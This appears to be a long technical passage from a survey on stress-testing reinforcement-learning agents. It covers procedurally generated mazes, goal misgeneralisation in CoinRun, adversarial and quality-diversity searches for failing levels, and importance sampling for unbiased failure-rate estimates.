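Mazes are popular for this research because it is easy to see what the generator can and can't build. Kruskal's algorithm generates the mazes in the table above and those in Procgen's Maze game. It starts with every cell walled off and goes through the walls in random order, removing each wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells, so every goal is reachable and there are no loops or open rooms.

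In Procgen's maze game, Cobbe and colleagues draw the maze size uniformly from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 and put the cheese, which is the agent's goal, at a random spot. Very small mazes have few possible layouts, so different seeds can give the same walls. A random test on new seeds may therefore include layouts that the agent has already trained on.

DeepMind Lab is a three-dimensional simulator built on the engine of the video game *Quake III Arena*. The agent sees the maze from eye level, so it has to explore and remember where it has been. The simulator builds a level from a grid of text characters that mark walls, starting points and goals. The random generator can place rectangular rooms, fill the space between them with winding corridors, and open connections between the rooms and corridors. In the goal-finding task, the goal stays in one place for the whole episode, and the agent restarts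 elsewhere in the maze each time it reaches the goal. Ruderman and colleagues used mazes from this simulator in their search for worst cases.

MiniGrid is a library of small two-dimensional grid worlds in which the agent turns left or right, moves forward and usually sees only a patch of cells in front of it. In its SimpleCrossing mazes, the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. Straight walls, each with a gap, cross the room, and the generator places the walls and gaps so that a route always exists. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained each agent on a single maze for 2 million steps and tested it on 1,000 others. It used one maze per agent to get a wide spread of results, including complete failures, because agents trained on several mazes tend to score close to the average.

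Studies of adversarially chosen levels often use a more open MiniGrid maze. Its generator scatters single blocks over an empty grid and puts the start and the goal in random free cells. Most of these mazes look nothing like mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm, and in some the blocks cut off the goal. Nearly empty rooms may therefore be common in one "maze" benchmark and absent from another.

### When the coin never moves

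In SimpleCrossing, the goal is always in the bottom right corner, so an agent that looks for the goal and one that just heads for that corner could do equally well on every level. Testing on random levels can't distinguish the two. CoinRun has the same weakness, since its coin is always at the right-hand end. The agent in the table that failed on only 1.7% of new levels might have been ignoring the coin.

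Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Procgen's CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, against the end wall, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They count it separately from failures of skill, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

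In the earlier notation, an agent that has learned to reach the coin and one that has learned to run to the right can have the same f(x) on every level with P(x) > 0. Their failure rates p are then equal, and random tests can't distinguish them. An adversary that only searches the generator's seeds can't distinguish them either, so it must also be able to move the coin.

They then varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents run past a moved coin far less often, and higher proportions helped more. At 2%, a test on random levels would barely have shown the problem, because an agent that still ignored the coin would fail on at most an extra 2% of levels, about the failure rate that a well-trained CoinRun agent had anyway. Rare levels can therefore have a large effect on what the agent learns while contributing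 little to p. This is an argument for letting an adversary find them and increase their share of training. A later section covers attempts to do this for goal misgeneralisation by choosing levels with high regret.

The agents did not completely ignore the coin, though. Even when it never moved in training, they missed a moved coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

To find out what the agents were heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. The policy had apparently learned to move right rather than to go to the wall, where the coin had always been. PPO also trains a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, before the agent passed through it. In a separate comparison of 950 images, whether a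 coin was visible made no clear difference to the critic's predictions. The policy and critic of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

Three further experiments moved or replaced objects in mazes:

- **Cheese in the corner.** In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner of a Procgen maze. When it appeared at random places, the agent went to the corner anyway. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region of up to 16 cells in size around that corner. Larger regions led to better results on fully random mazes, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.
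- **Colour or shape.** The goal in training was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line to get there. It had learned to follow colour more than shape, although the reward had never favoured either.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

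The colour experiment is harder to call a failure than the other two. Training did not determine whether the agent should prefer a yellow gem or a red line, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. In the other two experiments, the reward still came from the same object as in training, and the agent neglected it.

In every experiment, the behaviour was consistent across agents trained from different random seeds, although the situations that exposed it had zero probability under the agents' training distribution.

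### New levels and new distributions

Researchers use "generalisation" both for success on new levels from the training distribution and for success under a changed distribution. The standard Procgen test measures the first, and Langosco and colleagues measured the second with modified Procgen games. Two papers can differ in which they measure even if they use the same game and the same number of training levels. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trains on 500 CoinRun levels, as Cobbe and colleagues did, but tests on harder levels.

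Whether the failure rate p limits failures on a changed set of levels depends on the change. CoinRun's original generator draws a third of its levels at difficulty 3, so testing only on those makes each of them three times as likely. By the bound given earlier, the failure rate is then at most 3p, or about 5% for the agent that fails on 1.7% of random levels. Moving the coin creates levels that the generator never produces, so p gives no bound and the agent could fail on all of them.

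The same distinction applies to a search for mazes where the agent fails. An adversary that picks among seeds stays within the support of P, but one that edits walls can leave the support in a single edit, because opening a wall between two corridors of a Kruskal maze creates a loop, and Kruskal's algorithm never builds one.

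## Searching mazes and other levels for failures

Ruderman and colleagues studied agents that search DeepMind Lab mazes for a goal and do about as well as people on random mazes. To look for weaknesses that average performance didn't reveal, the researchers searched for mazes in which the agents did as badly as possible. The agents failed to find the goal in some of these mazes, including surprisingly simple ones.

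### Changing a maze until the agent fails

The search starts with a set of mazes, runs the agent several times in each one, and records how often the agent reaches the goal. It then keeps the mazes with the lowest success rates, changes some of their walls to make new mazes, and scores those the same way. Over many rounds, the search finds mazes in which the agent reaches the goal less and less often.

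*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach as derivative-free optimisation. The search needs only the agent's score on each maze, not access to its network. Gradients would be awkward to use anyway, because a wall is either there or not and can't change by a small amount.

A search like this beats random sampling only if mazes that cause failures tend to be within a few wall changes of other mazes that are hard for the agent. If the agent always failed on a few isolated mazes and always solved the rest, nearly every candidate would have the same perfect score, and changing walls would find failures no faster than drawing new mazes. A maze where the agent fails 20% of the time is a useful starting point only if some small change raises that rate, for example to 40%. Kohli and colleagues report large improvements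 over random testing, which suggests that the failing mazes do have neighbours that are also hard for the agent. Those neighbours may be just as unlikely under the training distribution P.

The scores also depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 90% of the time in every maze, and a search scores 1,000 mazes on 10 runs each. On average, the agent will fail five or more times in one or two of the mazes by chance. The search selects those mazes, so their scores overstate how often the agent fails in them. Running the agent again on the selected mazes gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

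To reveal the agent's mistakes, the search also has to keep the agent fixed. *Learning to Design Games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method that trained a maze generator to minimise the agent's return, but retrained the agent after each update of the generator. The return was minus the length of the agent's path. For an agent that has learned to navigate perfectly, the worst maze is therefore the one whose shortest route is longest, which is hard but doesn't cause the agent to make mistakes.

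### Could the training generator have built these mazes?

Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never found mazes with a high failure probability. In their plot of the number of mazes at each failure probability, most mazes are at the low end and a small fraction are close to 1.

If bad mazes are that rare in random draws, they contribute little to the failure rate p. For example, if none turned up in 10,000 random mazes, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that eliminating the agent's failures on all bad mazes would lower p by less than 0.03 percentage points. Retraining could lower p further only if it also helped on mazes where the agent fails occasionally.

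Removing many walls from the mazes found by the search made them much simpler, but the failure probability stayed high. The failures therefore did not depend on those walls, and the same weakness may affect many other mazes that differ only in them.

But each removed wall may also take the maze further from the training distribution. The random generator described earlier fills the space between rooms with winding corridors, so it probably never, or only extremely rarely, builds a maze with most of its corridors opened up. The simplified maze is better for understanding what goes wrong, but the original is more likely to be one that could have appeared in training.

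Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept their search closer to the training levels. They first trained a neural network to compress each level from a hand-written generator into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the level from that list. The search then changed those numbers instead of the level itself. Because the network was trained only on the generator's levels, it tends to produce similar ones, though the generator might not be able to build all of them.

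In a car-racing game, this search found a track with many sharp, unexpected corners where the agent crashed consistently and earned a reward of 0.13. On the agent's best track, a simple near-rectangle, it earned 0.99. Everett and colleagues describe the bad track as rare. In their other game, four agents harvest resources, and the search cut the average reward from 0.61 to 0.05. That drop is weaker evidence of a flaw in the agents, because even perfect agents would have earned less. Resources grow back faster when they are close together, and the search had spread them out.

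Everett and colleagues also trained new agents only on tracks where the original agent's crash rate was above 0.5. The new agents had a crash rate of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for agents trained on random tracks, but their reward was 5% lower because they drove more slowly. They do not specify which tracks they used for this comparison, but the tracks were probably random, because a crash rate of 0.11 would be surprisingly low on tracks selected for frequent crashes.

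If so, this is an early but easy case of robustness transfer. The original agents crashed in about one episode in nine, so random testing would have revealed the problem almost immediately. Slower driving helps on nearly any track with corners, so it addresses a shared cause of crashes rather than problems with particular tracks.

### Failing levels that carry over to other agents

Ruderman and colleagues found that failures transfer between agents with different architectures. To measure this kind of transfer, a tester finds mazes where agent A fails, runs agent B in them, and compares B's failure rate there with its failure rate on random mazes. Chance failures during the search do not inflate B's rate, because the search selects mazes using A's runs.

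When agent B fails on one of A's mazes, the maze may simply be difficult, for instance because the goal is far from the start. If the maze has few walls, though, the agents more likely picked up the same weakness in training. For example, if every training maze consists of narrow corridors, two quite different networks could both learn to follow walls and then get lost in an open room.

In *DreamTest*, more than half of the humanoid's logged failures also did not transfer between two versions of the same agent. One possible reason for the contrast with the mazes is that a log records every fall, including falls from poses where the agent usually stays up. A maze search looks for mazes where the probability of failure is near 1, so the failures it finds are less likely to reflect one unlucky run.

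### An archive of different mazes

A search for the single worst maze may keep finding mazes that expose the same weakness. Quality-diversity algorithms avoid this by searching for many different levels at once. The best known, MAP-Elites, sorts levels into a grid, called the archive, according to a few measured properties. It repeatedly makes a random change to a copy of a stored level, then places the new level in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring level.

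In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to MiniGrid mazes with a 16 × 16 layout. Their method, DSAGE, sorts mazes into an archive by the number of walls and by the average number of steps the agent takes over 50 episodes. The archive has 256 divisions for walls and 162 for steps, or 41,472 cells. Episodes last at most 648 steps, so an average of 648 means the agent never reached the goal. A maze scores 1 if it has a solution and 0 if not, which stops the archive from filling with impossible mazes.

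Testing the agent in a maze took 3.5 seconds on average. DSAGE saves time with a surrogate, a neural network that predicts what the agent will do. From the maze layout, it first predicts how often the agent will visit each square, and then whether the maze is solvable and how many steps the agent will take. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Run the quality-diversity search on the surrogate's predictions alone. About 1.5 million predictions take around 90 seconds, in which time the agent itself could be tested in only about 26 mazes.
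2. Pick one maze at random from each block of 8 × 6 cells in the predicted archive.
3. Run the real agent in those mazes and store them in the real archive according to what it did.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the new results.

The surrogate was quite inaccurate. It mispredicted the number of steps by 97 on average, and only 0.06% of the mazes in one test landed in exactly the predicted cell. These errors waste some of the agent's runs, but they can't add false failures to the archive, because it includes only results from real runs.

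| Method | Cells with a solvable maze | Share of all cells | Mazes tested to match MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites without a surrogate | 10,481 | 25% | 100,000 |
| Basic surrogate | 11,740 | 28% | 85,329 |
| DSAGE | 16,447 | 40% | 33,930 |

The basic surrogate predicts the number of steps directly, and the agent then tries every maze in the predicted archive. Drawing mazes at random did worse than all three methods.

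The agent was trained with ACCEL, a method that a later section covers. Bhatt and colleagues took four ACCEL agents trained from different random seeds, tested them on three standard hand-made mazes and kept the best, which solved all three every time. DSAGE then found a maze with very few walls where this agent got stuck in the top half and did not reach the goal in time. The agent succeeded in another maze that was cluttered and full of dead ends, so the number of obstacles was a poor guide to where it would fail.

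The archive does not show how often the agent fails on random mazes, because each cell holds one maze, however common or rare that kind of maze is. If each of the 256 squares is a wall with probability one half, as in the random mazes that started the search, a maze has 128 walls on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A maze with fewer than 80 walls would come up less than once in a billion draws.

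Bhatt and colleagues also placed the start and goal on the two empty squares furthest apart. In a nearly empty room with 240 free squares, random placement would produce that exact pair about once in 29,000 mazes, although many other pairs are almost as far apart. ACCEL changes its levels as the agent learns, so there is no fixed training distribution to compare these figures with.

### Positions that defeat a football team

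In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used an archive to test TiZero, then the leading agent for simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained at large scale for 45 days, through self-play and a hand-made series of scenarios. In their method, MADRID, a level is a set of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. Play stops after a goal or 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

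A team that starts next to its opponent's goal will often score, however well the opponent defends. MADRID therefore looks for high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return that the agent gets. Since nobody knows the best possible football policy, it compares TiZero with a weaker reference policy that starts from the same position:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

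V(A, B) is A's average result against B, with 1 for a goal by A, −1 for a goal by B and 0 for no goal. The estimate is high when the reference policy does better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself. The optimal policy would do at least as well against TiZero as the reference policy does, so apart from chance errors, the estimate can't exceed the true regret.

The 51 reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three hand-written bots. The archive has a layer for each policy, and each layer divides the pitch into 160 cells by where the ball is, for a total of 8,160 cells. MADRID takes a stored position, moves the players and ball by small random amounts, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is higher than that of the position already in the cell.

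In the final archive, the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other games ended without a goal. In about 90% of the positions found, the weaker policy did better than TiZero. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger weaknesses than earlier ones. High-regret positions occurred all over the pitch, but the highest-regret ones tended to be near TiZero's goal.

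On random positions, the average estimated regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was better than the reference policies. An average near zero is compatible with TiZero doing badly on many individual positions, and another comparison suggests that it did badly on some. Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version of the search that drew every position from scratch and kept the worst one in each cell. Early on, this version found about as much regret as MADRID, and it fell behind only later. Every position it kept was an ordinary random draw, so positions that look bad for TiZero can't be astronomically rare under random placement.

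Some of the recorded regret may still be luck, because each estimate averages only four games. Suppose that on some positions the reference policy scores in 30% of games, and nobody scores when TiZero plays itself. The reference policy then scores in all four games about 0.8% of the time. If the search tries 100 such positions in one cell, it has a 56% chance of recording a regret of 1 at least once, although the true regret is 0.3.

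Random player positions also differ greatly from those in a typical match, which develop from the kick-off. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst games to identify TiZero's mistakes, some of which seem likely to affect ordinary matches too. TiZero often passed to clearly offside players. It shot from narrow angles when moving a little towards the centre would have helped, and it rarely passed to better-placed teammates, though even the easiest hand-written bot did so.

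Other mistakes probably matter less when TiZero plays copies of itself. Its players always sprint, and its defenders tend to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving opponent with the ball could walk past three defenders and score. Its copies sprint too, so TiZero would rarely meet such an opponent in self-play. In some positions, TiZero also shot into its own goal.

MADRID can only find failures that at least one reference policy avoids. If every policy made the same mistake in a position, the estimated regret would be about zero and the search would discard that position. Ruderman and colleagues found that maze failures often recur in other agents. A search by estimated regret would miss many such failures unless one of the reference agents lacked the weakness. Searching by success rate alone would find them, but it could also return unsolvable mazes.

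### Scenario search in 2025 and 2026

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, noted that few studies of robustness consider changes to the environment's state, even though such changes arise naturally for robots. Recent testing tools make these changes easier to try. One is *Gimitest*, an open-source tool introduced by Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), which wraps around an existing simulator and runs the tester's code before and after each reset and step. The tester can then set the starting state or change the situation partway through an episode without rewriting the simulator.

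One experiment tested a publicly available agent for landing a spacecraft. The ground stayed the same, and only the initial horizontal and vertical push on the spacecraft varied. The experiment compared random testing with an evolutionary search, which builds on the pushes that gave the lowest reward, and with a fuzzing method, which favours pushes where small changes strongly affect the outcome. The agent landed safely after most pushes.

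The two guided searches found remaining failures in a few tight clusters, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. Only the random tests can show where failures are most common, because they cover the range of pushes evenly. A cluster in the guided searches may only reflect where the search spent a lot of time.

In another experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart. Gross and colleagues took starting states that the agent handled successfully, moved the pole closer to vertical and ran the agent again. They found more than 100 cases where the agent failed from the easier start. As with the nearly empty maze, a tester who tried only the conditions that look hardest would miss these failures.

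Gross and colleagues also tested an agent that plays second in Connect Four, where the first player opens by dropping a coin into one of seven columns. They tried all seven openings, and the agent won after four and lost after three. The three losses were avoidable, because Connect Four is a solved game and a perfect second player would win or draw after each of those openings.

If opponents chose their first column uniformly at random, the agent would lose 43% of its games. In self-play, its loss rate depends on where the first player tends to open. If that player had learned to always open in the central column, where the second player won, random tests against it would show no losses.

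*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) instead looks for properties of levels that make failure more likely. It tests two navigation agents, DD-PPO and Uni-NaVid, that search a simulated home for a target. A program can check any home for each suspected property, so the agents' success rates in homes with and without it can be compared directly.

| Agent | Homes where it did worse | Drop in success rate (percentage points) |
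|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | The target is visible from few places in its room | 28.5 |
| DD-PPO | The target is not visible from a doorway of its room | 22.5 |
| Uni-NaVid | The target comes into view only late on the shortest route | 37.3 |
| Uni-NaVid | The shortest route passes through many rooms | 34.8 |

The doorway comparison covers only rooms where the target is hard to see anyway. Both agents struggle with out-of-view targets, but DD-PPO's main weaknesses involve the room the target is in, while Uni-NaVid's involve getting to that room.

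Defining a weakness this way makes it possible to estimate its effect on random tests. Sampling homes from the training distribution P gives an estimate of the fraction q that have the property. If the success rate is lower by d in those homes, closing the gap would reduce the overall failure rate by q × d. For example, if the target is hard to see in 20% of random homes, DD-PPO's drop of 28.5 points accounts for 5.7 points of its failure rate. If the target is hard to see in only one home in 1,000, the same drop accounts for less than 0.03 points.

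### Are the found failures freak cases?

With enough computing power, an optimiser can probably find a level that defeats almost any agent. Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 33 episodes to make their simulated humanoid fall, compared with about 110,000 under random testing. A sceptic might therefore think the mazes where the agent fails are coincidences of one layout and one network's weights, and have no bearing on the agent's general ability.

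The simple mazes are good evidence against this view. If the failure depended on the exact arrangement of 100 walls, removing a few of them should usually eliminate it. Suppose a generator builds each of 100 possible walls independently with probability 1/2. Any particular maze then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but if the failure depends on only 10 of the walls, the pattern that causes it appears in about one maze in 1,000.

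Real generators don't place walls independently, though, and removing walls is only a partial test. An agent that fails when the other walls are absent might still succeed when they form a different pattern. For example, a winding corridor could guide it past the spot where it gets lost in an open room.

The transfer of failures between architectures is evidence against the other half of the sceptic's explanation, that they come from a coincidence in one network's weights. The search's success is also evidence against isolated coincidences, because the search depends on nearby mazes causing trouble too.

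These results don't show that the failures are common under P. The CoinRun agents' tendency to run past a moved coin was also easy to expose and consistent across agents, but it did not increase their failure rate on random levels.

To estimate how much a maze failure adds to the agent's overall failure rate, a tester could keep the few walls that seem to matter, redraw the rest of the maze from the generator many times, and measure how often the agent fails. The tester could then count how often that pattern of walls appears in ordinary random mazes. Neither measurement requires waiting for a rare failure. If the pattern appears in one maze in 1,000 and the agent fails on 60% of those, it contributes 0.06 percentage points to the failure rate. That would be 3% of all failures for an agent that fails on 2% of random mazes, but 60% for one that fails on 0.1%.

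## Turning found failures into an unbiased failure rate

A tester who knows which pattern of walls confuses an agent can work out how much that pattern adds to the failure rate p. Importance sampling estimates the whole of p, even if the tester doesn't know why the agent fails. The tester draws levels from a distribution Q that favours likely failures, then weights each result to correct for how much Q favours that level.

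The method uses the formula for p in a slightly different form:

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x).

The second sum is an average over levels drawn from Q, with each level x weighted by W(x) = P(x) / Q(x). The tester therefore draws n levels from Q, runs the agent once on each, adds up the weights of the levels where it failed and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly p, as long as Q gives non-zero probability to every level that P can produce and on which the agent can fail.

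Suppose that 0.1% of levels are hard, and that the agent fails 1% of the time on hard levels and never on the others. Its failure rate is then

p = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. If the tester draws a hard level half the time, each hard level gets the weight 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 episodes, about 5,000 are on hard levels and about 50 end in failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, which is correct, with a standard error of about 14%. Random testing would take five million episodes to produce 50 failures. Without the weights, the tester would have reported a failure rate of 0.5%, which is 500 times too high.

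The weights depend only on P and Q, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the tester misjudges which levels are hard. A bad choice of Q makes the estimate less precise, sometimes much less precise than random testing.

### Why the best sampling rule has a square root

If the agent either always fails or never fails on each level, the ideal Q draws only failing levels, in proportion to their probability under P. Every weight then equals the failure rate p, so a single episode gives the exact rate. But the tester would already have to know every failing level to construct this Q.

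When f(x) can lie between 0 and 1, the best rule is different. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) √f(x). The variance depends on Q only through the sum

Σ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least (Σ P(x) √f(x))², and it equals that minimum under the square-root rule.

Sampling in proportion to P(x) f(x), without the root, is no better than random testing if the agent has some chance of failing on every level. Substituting Q(x) = P(x) f(x) / p turns the sum into Σ P(x) p = p, and substituting Q = P also gives p. The tester sees many more failures, but most of them are on levels with a high f(x) and have small weights. The occasional failure on a level with a low f(x) has a very large weight and changes the estimate sharply.

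For example, suppose the agent always fails on half the levels and fails 1% of the time on the other half. If the tester samples levels in proportion to the square root of their failure probability, rather than the probability itself, the second kind of level comes up in 1 episode out of 11 instead of 1 in 101, and the variance of the estimate is about a fifth as large.

### Learning to predict failures from weaker agents

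The square-root rule requires f(x), which the tester doesn't know, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it. The final humanoid agent fell too rarely to provide good training data, since 300,000 episodes would contain only about three falls. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, and records of their training already existed.

The researchers discarded the start of training, when agents fail all the time, and trained the network on the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for a simulated racing car. The network learned to predict failure in each episode from the humanoid's starting pose or the shape of the track, and from how far training had progressed. For the humanoid, it also received the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

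This approach assumes that early versions of an agent fail in similar situations to the final one, but more often. The predicted probabilities don't have to be right for the final agent, because only their relative sizes affect Q. If they are all ten times too high, Q stays the same.

To draw levels from Q, Uesato and colleagues used rejection sampling:

1. Draw a level x from P.
2. Accept it with probability √f(x), using the predicted f, or else discard it and draw again.
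3. Run the agent on the accepted level.
4. If the agent fails, give the failure the weight Z / √f(x), where Z is the average of √f over a large separate sample of random levels.

The procedure accepts a pose half the time if the predictor gives it a 25% chance of failure, and 1% of the time if the predicted chance is 0.01%. Rejecting candidates takes little compute because the predictor is much faster than the simulator.

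Rejection sampling needs a generator for P but no formula for it. This is useful because realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely provide the explicit probabilities that classical importance sampling requires, according to *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026). For the humanoid, the generator picks one of about 60 million poses recorded while a different agent was standing successfully.

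The table compares the predictor with random testing. The first two rows show medians over five agents. In these rows, the search ran the agent only on the most dangerous-looking of 10,000 random poses or 1,000 random tracks. In the last two rows, an estimate counts as good enough when it is within a factor of three of the true failure rate at least 95% of the time.

| Episodes needed | Humanoid | Driving |
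|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 33 | 5 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| Failure rate, with the predictor | 15,000 | 750 |

For the humanoid, the predictor made finding a failure about 3,100 times faster but estimating the failure rate p only 34 times faster. A search can succeed by finding the same weakness every time, but estimating p requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes to it, including failures on poses that look fairly safe.

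Uesato and colleagues argue that their accurate estimates show the predictor had not badly neglected any kind of failure, since the weights would otherwise have made the estimates very erratic. They could check the estimates' accuracy because they also ran 20 million random episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for driving. A tester who uses the method to avoid random testing can't make that comparison.

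Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing produced no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. A workshop version of the paper reports that, in the median of five runs, the version picked by random testing fell once in 30,000 episodes. The version picked with the predictor fell once in 100,000, and the last version from training fell once in 50,000. Here, adversarial testing led to a lower failure rate on P without any retraining.

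### Old failures that no longer occur

A simpler way to look for failures is to rerun the levels where earlier versions of the agent failed, starting with the most recent failures. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, 11 times faster than random testing but 300 times slower than using the predictor. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid runs and in all the driving runs, although the agents still failed on other levels.

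The replay and the predictor both used records from training. The agents had learned to handle nearly all the recorded poses, but they still fell from new poses that the predictor rated as similar. This suggests training had fixed individual failures without fully removing their causes. A developer who tested only on old failures could wrongly conclude that the agent no longer failed.

A fixed list of test cases has the same weakness if developers train the system on it. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* selects 118 15-second driving situations and converts a system's weighted passes and failures into an accident rate per distance driven. The conversion assumes that the system handles each selected case about as well as the many situations that the case represents, which stops being true once the system has trained on the selected cases.

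In driving, there was another reason the replay found nothing. The agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test distribution P. Each agent had trained for roughly 270,000 episodes, but fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have come from P, and none of those had led to a failure that could be replayed.

Training on the harder tracks still reduced the failure rate about 20-fold. Because so few of the training tracks were in the support of P, almost all of this improvement must have carried over to tracks the agent had never seen. This is strong evidence that robustness transfer is possible. But people designed these tracks to be harder in a general way, and handling sharp turns probably takes skills that gentler turns also require. An adversary that exploits one agent's peculiarities may find levels from which the agent learns less.

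### What can go wrong with the weights

If the predictor gives a type of level a failure probability of zero, the tester never runs the agent on it, so the estimate leaves out failures on those levels however many episodes the tester runs. If the predicted probability is much too low but above zero, the estimate is still unbiased but usually wrong.

In the earlier example, suppose the agent also fails once in 100,000 attempts at the easy levels, which doubles p to about 0.00002. The tester still runs 10,000 episodes, half of them on easy levels. There is a 95% chance that the agent doesn't fail on any of the easy levels, in which case the estimate is around 0.00001, half the true value. In most of the remaining cases, the agent fails on one easy level, and that failure has a weight of almost 2, which raises the estimate to about 0.00021, ten times the true value. The average over many tests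 is correct, but a single test will nearly always be too low or far too high. When the agent doesn't fail on any easy level, the standard error doesn't reflect this problem, because the tester calculates it only from failures on hard levels.

Even when the sample contains many more failures than random testing would give, the estimate can fall far below the true rate if Q rarely samples failures that are reasonably likely under P. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this "under-coverage". *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, so it doesn't rely on an approximate standard error.

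Testers can cap the weights by including some ordinary random draws. If a fraction ε of the draws in Q come from P, no weight can exceed 1/ε, and the estimate needs at most about 1/ε times as many episodes as random testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if it includes at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. Their humanoid predictor also compares each pose with the 32 most similar recorded ones. If none is close, it predicts a failure probability near one half, so the tester tries unfamiliar poses often.

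Large weights are harder to avoid when the adversary acts at every step, because the weight of an episode is then the product of one ratio per step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of almost 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 1/38,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of quantities the adversary controls.

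The method trains a network to choose a distribution of disturbances for each state. With a pendulum that has to stay upright, for example, the network learns to push it further in the direction it is already leaning. Since the pendulum can fall either way, a search that settled on one direction would miss half of the failures. On four simulated systems, the method estimated the failure rate more accurately than random testing and older forms of importance sampling.

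The predictor can also fail if the agent develops new weaknesses. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that learning from earlier versions of the agent does not work if the final agent's failures are nothing like those of the earlier versions. Retraining on found failures makes this more likely. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), the researcher Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which, after one fault is fixed, another side of it or a completely new fault appears. A predictor fitted before the retraining would concentrate tests on failures that no longer occur, so the tester should fit a new one.

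### Adversarial traffic with known probabilities

Other drivers are harder to handle than starting poses, because each makes many decisions during an episode. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to cause crashes with an automated vehicle. They took the distribution P from a model of ordinary traffic that they had fitted to large records of real driving in Michigan. The model gives the probability of each manoeuvre in any situation on the road, so they could calculate a weight for every crash.

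Nearly all the simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time, which keeps the weights manageable. At selected moments, the most dangerous vehicle makes an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability the network has learned. For all other driving, the ratio of P to Q stays close to 1.

The method is called dense because it discards the steps where other drivers' choices hardly affect the chance of a crash. In a test on 400 metres of two-lane highway, it skipped 99.78% of steps. In a related task, ordinary reinforcement learning on all the steps made no progress because crashes were too rare to learn from.

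On this stretch of highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of episodes with adversarial traffic, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic. The raw crash rate was about 20,000 times too high, but the weighted rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took 190 million episodes with ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 with adversarial traffic.

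Those 91,000 episodes contain about 290 crashes. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would have given the same precision. The unequal weights therefore raised the number of crashes needed about tenfold, but the method was still about 2,100 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues also used the same adversarial traffic, without retraining it, to test a second vehicle model. The estimate was again accurate and about 1,000 times faster to obtain. The two models must therefore share enough weaknesses for traffic designed against one to be useful against the other, which is a form of failure transfer between agents.

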